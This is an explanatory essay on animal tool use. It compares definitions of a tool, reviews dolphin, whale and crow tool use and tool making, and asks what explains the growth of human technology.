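# Animal tool use and human technology: what separates them, and what explains the human take-off

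## What counts as a tool, and when did animals come to be seen as tool users?

Most biologists start from a rough definition of tool use as using a movable object that is not part of the body to act on something. Chimpanzees, crows, dolphins, sea otters and some wasps all do this. Some animals also make tools, which means changing an object so that it works as one, for example by snapping off a twig and stripping its leaves. Humans do all of this too, but no other species comes close to the way human technology grows. People inherit tools, use them to build other tools, and pass on a larger stock than they received.

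There are two main candidate explanations for the human take-off. One is general intelligence, an individual's cognitive ability across many kinds of problem. The other is recursive technology building, in which people repeatedly use existing technology to make further technology, so that much of their power comes from what earlier people left them. Both could be true, since a species may need a good deal of intelligence before it can start building this way. Choosing between them, or working out how much each contributed, requires a fair picture of what other animals do with tools, but researchers have never quite agreed on what a tool is.

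### Three definitions

The standard definition of a tool comes from the animal behaviour researcher Benjamin Beck, who published it in 1980 and revised it with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup in 2011. *Tool use by animals* (2021) reproduces the revised version, which defines a tool as an "unattached or manipulable attached environmental object" that an animal uses to change something more efficiently. The change may be to the shape, position or "condition" of another object, another organism or the animal's own body. The animal must also hold and directly manipulate the tool during or just before use, and be responsible for orienting it correctly.

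In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, the computer scientists St. Amant and Horton (2007) treat Beck's original definition as too loose in some places and too strict in others. They imagine a chimpanzee that finds a researcher's hat and puts it on. Read literally, Beck's definition makes the hat a tool, because wearing it changes the chimpanzee's condition. The same reasoning would make every twig in a bird's nest a tool. Their own definition requires the animal to control a freely manipulable external object for one of two purposes. One is to change a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction", such as striking, probing or wiping. The other is to affect the flow of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick or waves a sapling at an intruder.

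In *Tools of the Wild*, the archaeologists Michael Haslam and Abigail Desmond define tool use without reference to goals, as "the attentional use of enabling objects". An enabling object is one that makes new actions possible for its user. "Attentional" means that the animal senses that it is using the object, which an observer can judge from where it looks, reaches or echolocates. Their one restriction on the object is that it must be portable, so a watering can is a tool but a hose fixed to a house is not. They coined the word "fixels" for useful things that stay in place.

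Animals use objects to get food in several familiar ways. A chimpanzee pushes a stem into a termite mound and pulls out the insects that bite the stem. A thrush smashes snails against a favourite stone, a gull drops shellfish onto rocks, and a spider waits on its web.

The termite stem is a tool under all three definitions, but the thrush and the gull are not tool users under any of them. Beck excludes them because the bird holds the food, not the stone. St. Amant and Horton would ask whether the object the animal holds is the tool or the target. They compare a wasp that pounds the soil around its nest with a pebble and a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground. The motion is much the same, but the wasp uses the pebble to flatten the soil, so the pebble is a tool. The chimpanzee uses no tool, because the nut it holds is the thing it wants to open. Haslam and Desmond would call the thrush's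 stone and the gull's rocks fixels, like the corals on which wrasse break open shellfish.

The web is harder to classify. Beck's revised definition ordinarily excludes it, as does the portability rule, because it is attached to its surroundings and the spider does not wield it. St. Amant and Horton exclude nests because they are static, and a web is similar in that respect. But a spider also feels its prey through the threads, which sounds much like mediating the flow of information. Their requirement of control probably still excludes the web. Silk that the spider picks up may qualify, however. Shumaker told Michigan Public (2011) that the bolas spider, which makes a ball of silk and uses it to catch passing insects, is an example of a tool user.

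The definitions mostly agree on the textbook cases but differ on stranger ones, three of which are at the bottom of this table.

| Case | Beck, as revised | St. Amant and Horton | Haslam and Desmond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termite-fishing stem | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Thrush's anvil | Not a tool | Not a tool | Fixel |
| Rocks under a gull's dropped shells | Not a tool | Not a tool | Fixel |
| Spider's web | Not a tool unless held | Probably not a tool | Fixel |
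| Hook on an anchored string, swung to catch a bucket | Tool | Tool | Not a tool, because attached |
| Stone wedged under an anvil to steady it | Tool | Not a tool | Probably a tool |
| Object that a crab carries as cover | Tool | Not a tool | Tool |

The wedge matters most for the comparison with humans, because a stone that steadies an anvil is supporting another tool. St. Amant and Horton compare it to a carpenter clamping a piece of wood before sanding it. They treat the clamping as useful preparation and the sanding as the tool use. Anyone who accepts that distinction will count fewer layered techniques in animals.

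The choice of definition changes the overall classification less than the argument over it might suggest. St. Amant and Horton reviewed 50 borderline cases listed by Beck and agreed with him on 39. Seven counted as tool use only under Beck's definition, including a chimpanzee stacking boxes to reach fruit. Four counted only under theirs, and three of those were humans operating a rifle or a plough. The fourth was a bird pulling up a string with food tied to the end, though they prefer to exclude this case in the main text of the same paper.

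Haslam and Desmond's definition also fails to fit one of their own examples. Their opening paragraph includes a cricket that carves a hole in a leaf to amplify its song, but a leaf still growing on its plant is not portable, as their definition requires. St. Amant, looking back on the Oxford University Press blog, acknowledged that the new definition was no simpler than Beck's and that it is not obvious that wasps have "goals". Beck had warned in 1980 that tool use "dovetails imperceptibly with other categories of behavior", and nobody has since found a clear boundary.

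### Making a tool and passing it on

Beck's scheme has four ways of making a tool. An animal can *detach* an object from whatever holds it, such as by snapping a branch from a tree. It can *subtract* material, such as by stripping leaves from a stem. It can *add or combine* parts. The classic human example is a stone point fixed to a shaft, which archaeologists call a composite tool. Finally, it can *reshape* material, such as by bending a straight wire into a hook.

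Making one tool may take more than one of these. Haslam's *The Other Tool Users*, in Scientific American, describes capuchin monkeys in Brazil's Serra da Capivara National Park that break off twigs, bite them to size and strip the leaves, then use them to get at lizards in crevices. The same monkeys smash stones against rocks embedded in a larger block, apparently to make quartz dust, which they lick or sniff. The blows also knock off sharp flakes that closely resemble those found at some early human sites. When Haslam wrote, no one had seen a capuchin use a flake. If making a tool means changing an object so that it works as a tool, these flakes are only debris. This is a problem for archaeologists, who usually have flakes but cannot observe the behaviour behind them.

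How an animal acquires a technique is separate from how the technique works. Social learning is learning helped by watching others or by contact with what they leave behind. Copying is a narrower form of social learning, in which the learner reproduces the form of a behaviour or object. Sea otters return to the same places on the shore to break shellfish, and the piles of shells and damaged stones may attract young otters that are learning to use tools, without any of them copying a movement. Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on social explanations and neglected what animals can work out alone.

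Cumulative culture consists of socially learned practices that improve step by step as they pass from one individual to the next. For example, someone learns to make a spear, finds a better way to bind the point, and teaches the better version to others, who can then improve it further. Social learning alone isn't enough, because a group of animals can keep up a tradition for centuries without improving it if each generation only learns to do what the last one did.

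### How "man the toolmaker" fell

Benjamin Franklin thought of tools as unique to humans, and the idea lasted a long time. It is a bad starting point because, as the blog essay *What is a tool?* points out, defining tool use as something only humans do settles the question before anyone has looked at an animal.

Naturalists recorded tool use in animals from the 1700s onwards. In the 1860s the English naturalist John Lubbock suggested that nut cracking by primates could be a forerunner of human stone flaking. In the 1880s a British sea captain, Alfred Carpenter, described macaques using stone tools on the coast of what is now Myanmar, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed. According to Scientific American, researchers rediscovered the behaviour only in early 2005, while surveying damage from the Indian Ocean tsunami.

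Jane Goodall's observations had a very different reception. The anthropologist Louis Leakey had been finding fossil humans and stone tools beside ancient lakes in eastern Africa. He wanted some idea of what the people there had been doing, so he sent Goodall to watch chimpanzees at Gombe, on the shore of Lake Tanganyika. There, in the 1960s, she saw them make tools as well as use them, fishing for termites with plant stems. A close relative of humans preparing its own equipment in the wild was much harder to reconcile with the idea of "man the toolmaker" than a few odd reports of animals picking up stones. The news probably also carried more weight because it came through Leakey, whose reputation rested partly on ancient tools.

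The Gombe tools rotted within weeks, whereas Leakey's stone tools had lasted more than a million years. In the 1970s, researchers found western chimpanzees cracking nuts with stones. These tools could survive in the ground, and archaeologists have since dug up old tools used by chimpanzees, capuchins and macaques. The oldest layer of capuchin tools is between 2,400 and 3,000 years old.

### How far tool use has spread

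Haslam and Desmond (2026) report in *Why Don't All Animals Use Tools?* that researchers have found hundreds of nonhuman species using tools since the middle of the twentieth century. These include ants, crabs, archerfish, elephants and orangutans. The number of species is little guide to how common tool use is within each one. Most individual chimpanzees do not use stone tools, Haslam and Desmond point out, and most dolphins, monkeys, octopuses and crows seem to use no tools at all. They concede that researchers still cannot predict when, why and in which animals tool use will arise.

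In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg of the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna published a study of Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow that scratches itself with objects it picks up. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* recounts that they offered Veronika a deck brush over 70 trials. The cow gripped the handle with its tongue and moved the brush to different parts of its body, which fits all three definitions of tool use. More surprisingly, it used the two ends of the brush differently, depending on the part it wanted to scratch. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg call this multipurpose tool use, and Scientific American reports that researchers had consistently documented it in only one other nonhuman species, chimpanzees.

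This evidence comes from one cow, Veronika, whose life has been unusual. She has lived a long time, outdoors, with daily human company and plenty of objects to handle. Osuna-Mascaró does not think she is "the Einstein of cows", and there are anecdotal reports of tool use in cattle from South Asia. If that is right, many cattle may have the ability but never get the chance to show it. In the announcement by the university, Vetmeduni, Auersperg emphasized what people "bother to look for". In June 2026, Eder (2026), in *Studie zeigt*, reported that Finnish researchers had also shown tool use in bumblebees.

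### Why a tool says little about the mind behind it

An animal's place on a list like this doesn't show that it is clever. Shumaker told Michigan Public that equating tool use with intelligence is one of the most widespread myths about tool use, and he gave the bolas spider as a counterexample.

Crabs show why. Sponge crabs carry shells, rocks or algae over their bodies as camouflage. Their back legs point upward on mobile joints and have spines and hooks for gripping the load, so evolution has built much of the technique into the body. A crab with legs like that does not need to reason about camouflage. (It does need to be a tool user in the first place, and under St. Amant and Horton's definition it isn't one, since cover that merely sits there produces no dynamic interaction.)

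More impressively, some *Aphaenogaster* ants that find liquid food on the forest floor look for a bit of leaf or soil, soak up the liquid with it and carry it home. If they cannot find a piece of the right size, they make one from something larger. Haslam and Desmond compare this with the human sequence of noticing a need, finding materials, making the tool and using it. The two look alike from the outside, but the behaviour alone gives no reason to conclude that the ant thinks through the steps as a person does. The ants do show that an animal can select and even make a tool with a very small brain.

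Octopuses are a contrasting case, because few biologists doubt that they are intelligent. Some gather coconut shells and shelter in them, which may well involve planning. The blanket octopus holds venomous jellyfish tendrils along its arms for protection, which could be foresight or an inherited habit. A single observation can't show which. An experimenter would have to change the problem, by removing the usual material or offering an unfamiliar object that could do the same job, and see whether the animal finds a new solution.

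## What do dolphins and whales use and make?

Dolphins and whales have large brains and learn much from each other, but they have no hands and live in water, where nothing burns. This makes them useful for studying how much of human technology depends on intelligence and how much on the body and its surroundings. Researchers have described only a handful of techniques that might count as tool use in these animals. The best known is sponge carrying, or "sponging", which Rachel Smolker and colleagues described in 1997 among bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia.

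### Hunting with a sponge

The dolphin first looks for a cone-shaped sponge, sometimes for up to ten minutes, then pulls it off the seabed and wears it over its beak. It swims slowly along the bottom of a deep channel, disturbing the sand and rubble. When a fish darts out, the dolphin drops the sponge, since it cannot catch anything with its beak covered, and may surface for a quick breath. It then goes back down, roots the fish out, swallows it whole and picks up the sponge again.

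Mann, Sargeant and colleagues worked out this sequence in *Why Do Dolphins Carry Sponges?* (2008), partly by watching four dolphins for 71 minutes in exceptionally clear water. They also recorded ten females surfacing to breathe. The females wore sponges during about 80% of their longer spells at the surface but only 25% of those under three seconds, when they seemed to be in the middle of a chase. This fits the idea that dolphins use the sponge for searching.

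Bottlenose dolphins can find buried fish by echolocation, sending out clicks and listening for the echoes, and in the Bahamas they do so while barely touching the sand. Patterson and Mann (2011), in *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, attribute the spongers' different method to their prey. Sound bounces back most strongly where density changes sharply, and over 90% of a typical fish's echo comes from its swim bladder, a gas-filled organ. The barred sandperch, which seems to be the spongers' main prey, has no swim bladder. Its flesh is only slightly denser than seawater, so it returns a weak echo, and it hides among broken rock, shell and coral that return echoes of their own. To find this fish, a dolphin has to poke around in the rubble with its beak, which the sponge protects.

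To test the idea, Patterson and Mann imitated the dolphins. One diver pushed a dead sponge along the seabed on a two-metre pole while another filmed. In 13.3 hours they flushed out 134 animals, of which 78% had no swim bladder. When divers swam over the seabed without disturbing it, the figure was 19%. The sponge turned up a barred sandperch about every nine minutes. The experiment is good evidence of which animals a sponge can flush out, but the evidence of what the dolphins eat is weaker. It includes a few photographs of spongers with small fish that resemble the expected prey.

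### What sponging costs

Most Shark Bay dolphins never use sponges. In 2008, Mann and colleagues estimated that 11% of adult females did. In 2025, the marine biologist Ellen Jacobs told the Associated Press that about 30 dolphins did, or 5% of the population the researchers study. These percentages are of different groups, so they do not show a decline. Unrelated dolphins in the bay's western gulf, 110 km away, also use sponges.

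The females that sponge lead rather different lives from the others, as Mann and colleagues found:

| | Spongers | Other females |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent foraging | 53% | 30% |
| Time alone or only with a calf | 83% | 49% |
| Number of associates | 15 | 44 |
| Surviving calves per year | 0.156 | 0.132 |

The difference in calves was not statistically significant, so sponging doesn't seem to reduce the number of offspring females have, and nobody has shown that it increases it. Spongers used sponges for 96% of their foraging time. Even if a sponge counts as in use for only half the time a foraging dolphin is underwater, tool use takes up more than 17% of a sponger's total time, compared with less than 3% for wild chimpanzees and orangutans. By this measure, spongers spend more time using tools than any other known animal except humans, but they use only one kind of tool for one job.

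The sponge also interferes with the dolphin's hearing, because dolphins receive echoes through the lower jaw. In *Cultural transmission of animal tool-use driven by trade-offs*, Jacobs, Wei and colleagues (2025) simulated how clicks travel through two kinds of sponge. Both distorted the signal, but *Echinodictyum mesenterinum*, the species dolphins use most, distorted it less. Jacobs also found, using an underwater microphone, that dolphins keep clicking while they sponge, so they apparently have to make sense of distorted echoes. Each sponge distorts the echoes differently, and a dolphin replaces its sponge after 68 minutes on average.

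In Georgetown University's *Some Dolphins Use Tools to Hunt, Revealing Insights Into Cultural Transmission*, Mann compares this distortion to "wearing the wrong prescription eyeglasses". Mann adds that other dolphins occasionally try a sponge, but apparently only once. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the distortion explains why sponging takes so long to learn and why only spongers' calves learn it. That is plausible, but a simulation of sound doesn't measure how hard a calf finds the task. Difficulty also can't be the whole explanation, because sons spend as many years with their mothers as daughters do and mostly don't take up sponging.

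### From mother to calf

Mann and colleagues knew the sex of 19 spongers' offspring that survived to weaning. Ten of the 11 daughters became spongers, but only 2 of the 8 sons did. The researchers also followed 101 offspring of non-spongers and never saw any of them with a sponge. They suggest that few sons become spongers because adult males depend on alliances with other males, which would be hard to maintain if they spent their days alone in deep channels.

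Sponging runs in families, so it could also be genetic. In 2005 Michael Krützen and colleagues considered ten ways a gene for sponging might be inherited and decided that social learning was the better explanation, even though nearly all spongers shared a type of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring. Habitat alone also seemed an unlikely explanation, since non-spongers used the same channels. Kevin Laland and Vincent Janik replied that nobody can rule out every alternative, and that genes, habitat and learning may all contribute.

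Wild, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-network-based diffusion analysis reveals vertical cultural transmission of sponge tool use*, tried to meet this objection by testing the explanations against each other. Their method, network-based diffusion analysis, asks whether the order in which animals take up a behaviour follows the connections between them. Using sightings from the western gulf between 2007 and 2018, they drew up four networks:

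- mothers and their offspring
- other dolphins that spent time together
- dolphins whose home ranges overlapped, as a stand-in for shared habitat
- dolphins that were genetically related

The analysis covered 415 dolphins, 62 of them spongers. The mother-and-offspring network alone received about 84% of the statistical support, and every other network or combination received less than 10%. Mitochondrial type had no detectable effect on how fast a dolphin learned.

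Wild and colleagues treated 44 of the 62 spongers as having known the technique from the start and had no maternity data for another nine, which left only nine dolphins whose learning the model could explain. With so few dolphins, some of the estimates are very imprecise. Daughters learned from their mothers at an estimated 126 times the rate of sons, but the plausible range runs from about 10 to 2,900. Still, in both gulfs, every sponger whose mother the researchers could identify had a sponging mother, and it is hard to see what besides learning would explain both this and the results on habitat and relatedness.

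### Shelling spreads among companions

Some Shark Bay dolphins also catch fish by a method researchers call shelling. The dolphin chases a fish into the empty shell of a giant sea snail, pushes its beak into the opening and lifts the shell above the surface. Then it shakes the shell until the water drains and the fish drops into its mouth. Whether this is tool use depends on whether the shell counts as a trap or merely as the food's container.

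Sonja Wild writes in TheScienceBreaker that her team saw only 19 dolphins shelling, a total of 42 times, between 2007 and 2018. The University of Leeds says this is probably an undercount because a bout lasts only a few seconds. In *Integrating Genetic, Environmental, and Social Networks to Reveal Transmission Pathways*, Wild, Hoppitt and colleagues (2020) compared the spread of shelling with networks of association, genetic similarity and shared environment. Its spread followed the association network, mostly between dolphins that were not mother and calf.

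A marine heatwave in 2011 destroyed much of the bay's seagrass and killed many of the snails. In the University of Bristol's *Shelling out for dinner*, the researchers speculate that this helped by leaving more empty shells around, which gave more chances to learn.

Sponging doesn't stay in a few families because dolphins can learn foraging techniques only from their mothers, since shelling shows that they can learn from others too. Among whales, learned behaviour can spread much further. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes humpbacks that smack the water with their tails to corral fish. Observers first saw one or two whales do it, and over 26 years the number rose to 241 of 653 identified whales as the behaviour spread between whales that associated with each other. The whales use no tool for this, but its spread shows that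 a lack of social learning is probably not why cetaceans have so little technology.

### Killer whales that trim kelp

Killer whales provide a clearer case of tool making. *Manufacture and use of allogrooming tools by wild killer whales* (Weiss, John and colleagues, 2025) describes a behaviour in the "southern residents", a population of 73 whales off Washington state. A whale bites off the end of a bull kelp stalk and positions the piece between itself and a partner, and the two roll it between their bodies, often for several minutes. The researchers call this allokelping, from the Greek for "other", because it involves a partner.

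People had studied this population for 50 years without noticing the behaviour, until the team began flying drones with better cameras. Rachel John, then a master's student, saw what looked like a brown stick between two whales, and the team went back through its footage and found the same thing repeatedly. They saw it on 8 of the 12 days in the study, in both sexes, at all ages and in all three pods. According to the University of Exeter, whales most often paired up with close maternal relatives and with others of a similar age.

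Nobody yet knows what the behaviour is for. The choice of partners suggests that it may strengthen social bonds, as grooming does in primates. It may also remove dead skin, which some other killer whales seem to do by rubbing themselves on smooth stone beaches. The southern residents have never been seen doing that. Both explanations could be true, and the footage is not enough to tell. Comparing the whales' skin before and after would be a first step towards finding out. It is also unclear how young whales learn the technique.

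The university calls this the first evidence of tool making by marine mammals, but that depends on what counts as making a tool. Benjamin Beck's scheme counts detaching an object as tool making, so a dolphin that tears a sponge off the seabed arguably makes a tool too. The killer whales do a little more, since they select a stalk and cut it to a usable length.

### Is a bubble net a tool?

A year earlier, Szabo, Bejder and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Solitary humpback whales manufacture bubble-nets as tools to increase prey intake* that humpbacks make tools out of bubbles. A whale swims in a circle around a patch of krill, the small crustaceans it feeds on, and releases bubbles from its blowhole. The bubbles rise as a curtain, which krill tend to avoid. The whale makes smaller and smaller rings inside the first, then swims up through the middle with its mouth open.

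Szabo and colleagues filmed whales with drones in Southeast Alaska and fitted five with tags that carried cameras and motion sensors. The bubble nets they measured had between one and six rings. On average, the outermost ring enclosed about seven times the area of the innermost. The bubbles in the innermost ring were closer together, which would leave fewer gaps for krill to escape through. The whales produced this closer spacing by releasing bubbles faster while swimming at the same speed, so they appear to control the shape of the net.

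The claimed benefit is less certain. The estimate of a sevenfold increase in prey assumes that no krill escape, which the researchers consider unlikely. A whale also lunges only once per dive when using a net, but may lunge up to 15 times without one. In wider surveys, only 21 of 742 humpbacks were making nets alone, so the method is probably worthwhile only when krill are thinly spread and near the surface.

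To judge whether the net is a tool, Szabo and colleagues use the original wording of Beck's definition and point out that the bubbles are external and unattached. But the same definition requires the user to hold or carry the tool during or just before use. A whale carries the air in its body but cannot hold the net once it has released the bubbles. Haslam and Desmond's requirement that a tool be portable is at least as hard for the net to meet. The net resembles a spider's web, which is also a trap made from something the animal's body supplies, so anyone who counts one as a tool should probably reconsider whether the other is one too. Whether or not it is a tool, the net soon disappears, and the whale has to make an entirely new one next time.

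### How much do hands and water explain?

None of these animals joins two parts together or uses one tool to shape another. They may be unable to, however intelligent they are, because they have no hands.

Vaesen (2012), in *The cognitive bases of human tool use*, compared humans with other primates on nine capacities that are supposed to be crucial to tool use, including hand-eye coordination, causal reasoning and language, and found striking differences in eight. In a commentary, "Look, no hands!", Patterson and Mann point out that primates account for only about 10% of documented cases of animal tool use, and that good control of a beak, trunk or claw may be enough for tool use. They accept that several of Vaesen's capacities help advanced technology to accumulate, but deny that an animal needs them to use a tool.

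Sponging supports that claim. Dolphins can even move objects without touching them. *Captive Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Spontaneously Using Water Flow to Manipulate Objects* describes animals that create currents to carry objects. But using a tool is less demanding than tying a stone to a stick, and the commentary wasn't meant to show, and doesn't show, that an animal without hands could do that.

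Suppose a community of modern human engineers found themselves in dolphin bodies but kept their general technical knowledge. Could they eventually build an industrial civilisation?

An optimist would say that most jobs break down into simple actions, each of which a group without hands could do slowly. They might drag a saw back and forth with seaweed ropes, build rafts, and work on the rafts with machinery driven by the tides. Once they had a dry surface, they could try to make fire and then metal.

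Each step seems to need tools from a later one. Shark teeth would soon break if used as a saw. Lashing a stone firmly to a handle is difficult even with fingers, and a dolphin using its snout might take so long that the lashings rotted before it finished. Smelting needs fire, and fire needs a dry place such as a raft, where a dolphin would be nearly helpless. The imaginary dolphins face two obstacles, lacking hands and living in water. With hands, they could tie knots and chip stone, but they still couldn't smelt or forge as long as they had to stay in the water.

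Nobody can run this experiment, and failing to think of a route doesn't prove that none exists. If the engineers failed, it would show that intelligence and knowledge aren't enough without a suitable body and materials. If they succeeded, we would learn much less about what clever dolphins could do from scratch, because the engineers would already know that metal and electricity were worth pursuing.

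Water also makes it harder for tools to accumulate. *The fourth dimension of tool use* suggests that young animals learn more easily where old tools lie around for them to practise with. The stones that capuchin monkeys use to crack nuts stay beside the anvil, but strong currents carry used sponges away. A dolphin may carry a sponge around for later use, but its calf will not have a supply of old ones to practise with.

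This has more to do with sponges and currents than with the sea in general. Sea otters have forepaws that can hold things, use stones and leave lasting piles of broken shell, yet their technology hasn't grown either. Chimpanzees live on land and have hands and plenty of wood and stone, but they haven't developed anything like human technology. A dolphin's body and habitat may well be enough to stop it from developing such technology, but something else must be holding chimpanzees back.

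## What do crows and cockatoos make?

Birds have no hands either, but crows and parrots can hold a twig down with their feet while they work on it with their beaks, and they live among plants that are good material for tools. New Caledonian crows, which live on islands in the South Pacific, are probably the most skilled toolmakers among wild birds. They use their tools to pull prey out of holes and crevices. The biologist Gavin Hunt described their hooked tools in 1996, after only four glimpses of crows making them.

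Tools are a modest part of the crows' lives. Troscianko and Rutz (2015), in *Activity profiles and hook-tool use of New Caledonian crows*, fitted wild crows with video cameras and got usable footage from ten. Only four used tools while the cameras were running. Across all ten, tools accounted for about 3% of total time and 19% of foraging time. Dolphins that hunt with sponges depend on their tools far more, though crows put much more work into making theirs.

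### Making a hook from a forked twig

The crow first chooses a forked plant stem. One branch will become the shaft of the tool. The crow cuts off the other branch just above the fork and then cuts the stem just below it, which leaves a stick with a stub of the joint at one end. It holds the stick underfoot and removes small pieces of wood from the stub to form a neat hook.

*The crafting of hook tools by wild New Caledonian crows* (Hunt and Gray, 2004) describes an adult crow and its young making ten hook tools in much the same way each time. Hunt and Gray thought the sculpting mattered most, because chimpanzees and woodpecker finches don't sculpt their wooden tools.

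A larger sample showed more variety. Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015), in *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, gave wild-caught crows forked stems and a log with meat hidden in drilled holes. Eighteen crows made 85 hooked tools that the researchers could analyse. Sixteen sometimes pulled a branch off instead of cutting it, and a single pull could produce a crude hook that worked. At least 12 crows stripped bark from the hooked end, and ten bent the shaft into a curve. Klump and colleagues suggest that hook making began with the single pull and that crows added the other steps later. That is plausible, but an experiment on living crows can't show the order in which their ancestors added the steps.

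The raw material also matters. In a second experiment, seven crows each received eight stems, ranging from green and flexible to woody and rigid. They made fewer hooked tools from the stems at either extreme. Crows in two places may therefore make different tools because different plants grow there, and researchers have to check this before they attribute the difference to tradition.

Hooked tools seem to be worth the effort of making them. The broadcaster VOA reported that crows in experiments at the University of St Andrews got food out several times faster with hooked tools than with straight twigs. *Strong between-site variation in New Caledonian crows' use of hook-tool-making materials* describes a wild crow that apparently switched to a better tool partway through a hunt. The bird probed the ground briefly with what may have been a grass stem, then flew 20 to 30 metres to some shrubs.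 It spent a minute or two making a new tool, flew back to the same spot and pulled out its prey within seconds. The observers were too far away to see the tool's shape, but the bird's movements looked like hook making.

### Betty's bent wire

The discovery that crows bend their twigs changed how researchers interpret a famous experiment. In 2002, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik described a captive female named Betty in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*. A small bucket of food was inside a vertical tube, and Betty and a male could choose between a hooked wire and a straight one. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

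The researchers then repeatedly offered the pair a single straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire still straight. Another seven trials didn't count because a bird dropped the wire into the tube and couldn't get it back. Betty usually wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape and pulled the other end sideways. She had used ready-made hooks before, but she had never seen one bent, and her only known experience with pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Weir and colleagues concluded that at least one crow could modify a tool in a new way for a specific task.

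Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, proposed a less dramatic explanation: Betty came from the wild as a young bird, so she may have been following a bending routine she already had. Ten of the 18 crows in the earlier experiment had bent their twigs, and the team had since seen wild crows do the same. One captive bird wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, much as Betty had done. Twigs are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants, and the same force leaves a sharp bend in soft wire.

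This accounts well for the movement, but it is less clear why Betty bent the wire when she did. In all but one case she first tried the straight wire, for about 15 seconds on average, which could mean she saw it wouldn't work. But crows often adjust the shafts of ordinary twigs while they forage, so the bending could be routine too. Rutz and colleagues point out that a simple control, giving the bird a task that a straight wire can solve, would have shown whether it bends the wire anyway. They don't rule out that Betty understood something about hooks, but they think captive rooks, which have also made hooks from wire, are now the better evidence for invention, because nobody has seen rooks use foraging tools in the wild.

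### Cutting a tool out of a leaf

The crows also make tools from the leaves of the screw pine, or pandanus, which have barbs along their edges. The fibres run parallel to the edge, so a strip tears off straight. To make a simple pandanus tool, a crow typically cuts into the edge of the leaf and tears along the fibres, then makes a second cut farther along and tears back until the two tears meet. The resulting strip has a row of barbs down one side that can hook food out of a hole.

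A "stepped" tool takes more cuts. The crow starts at what will be the narrow tip and works away from the trunk, alternately cutting and tearing so that the strip gets wider in stages. It then moves its beak past the end of the last tear, cuts in from the edge to about the same depth, and tears back towards the trunk. The finished tool has a thin tip for probing and a sturdy base to hold. It leaves a gap of exactly the same shape in the leaf, so researchers can measure a tool they never saw.

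*Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* (Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three designs of crow tool: wide strips about 15 cm long, narrower strips about 23 cm long, and stepped tools. Crows in different areas make different designs and have kept to them for decades, with no obvious ecological reason. Some researchers suspect that the stepped design developed from the wide one, which would make it a possible case of cumulative culture.

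A crow can apparently make these tools without knowing what the barbs do. Holzhaider, Hunt and Gray (2010) report in *The development of pandanus tool manufacture in wild New Caledonian crows* that in earlier experiments most adults paid no attention to whether a wide tool had barbs or which way they pointed. The birds may simply learn a sequence of actions that produces a tool with the barbs pointing the right way.

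### What young crows inherit and what they learn

The University of Oxford's *Natural-born tool makers* describes four hand-raised crows. People regularly showed two of them how to get food out of a hole with a twig. The other two never saw anyone use a tool. By the age of 79 days, all four could get food out of crevices with sticks, so a crow can use a stick without ever having seen anyone use a tool.

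In *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*, Kenward, Rutz and colleagues (2006) found that demonstrations did have some effect. They ran control sessions in which the person put meat beside the hole at the same intervals but never touched a twig. Crows that had seen the demonstrations handled twigs and pushed them into holes more often, and preferred objects they had seen the person handle. Even so, all four began using tools successfully at similar ages. Before they got any food this way, the young birds made repetitive movements that resembled parts of adult tool use, which is good evidence that the crows inherit some of the movements themselves.

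Pandanus tools seem to need more learning. One of the untutored birds, Corbeau, made and used a pandanus tool less than three hours after first seeing the plant. But the untutored birds' tools were crude and lacked the steps that wild adults cut into theirs. The birds had fresh leaves for only a short time, so they may have lacked practice rather than an adult to copy. In another test, though, four captive adults with no experience of pandanus made no tools from the leaves.

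In the wild, learning takes a year or more. Holzhaider and colleagues recorded six young crows making 615 pandanus tools on the island of Maré, where adults make the wide design. At first the young birds mostly ripped at the leaves at random. From about four months they began to cut and tear in a coordinated way, but sometimes the two tears didn't meet and the strip stayed on the leaf. Sometimes they made the cuts in the wrong order, which left the barbs pointing the wrong way. Most could make a proper tool by 10 to 12 months, but they didn't work at adult speed until their second year.

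Young crows can survive all this failure because their parents feed them. When a crow called Cain was four to six months old, his father pulled out 192 pieces of meat at the feeding tables and fed Cain 103 times. Up to six months of age, young crows mainly used tools that other crows had left, and in at least 38 of 94 cases a parent had just been using the same one. When they cut their own tools, they often started at gaps or damage in a leaf, where part of the work was already done. Holzhaider and colleagues saw no teaching, and the young birds rarely paid obvious attention while their parents made tools, but were much more interested in watching them extract food.

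If young crows don't copy the movements, local tool designs must persist in some other way. Jelbert and colleagues tested one possibility, that a crow remembers what a tool looks like and makes its own to match. They call this mental template matching and compare it with the way a young songbird memorises a song and later practises until its own version matches.

In one experiment, eight crows learned to drop pieces of card into a vending machine for food. For each bird, the machine rewarded only one size, either large (40 by 60 mm) or small (15 by 25 mm). Then the crows got a big sheet of card and had to tear off their own pieces, with no examples in sight. The researchers rewarded half of these pieces at random, so the birds couldn't discover the right size by trial and error. After 20 pieces, each bird learned that the other size earned food, then took the test again.

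On average, the crows tore pieces about two and a half times larger in area when large card had earned them food than when small card had. Six of the eight birds each showed a clear difference. The large template had more than six times the area of the small one, so most of the birds seem to have remembered roughly whether the rewarded card was big or small, not its exact dimensions. One adult, Emma, did much better. Of her 40 pieces, 39 were closer to the size that had earned food, and she sometimes trimmed a piece that was too long before using it.

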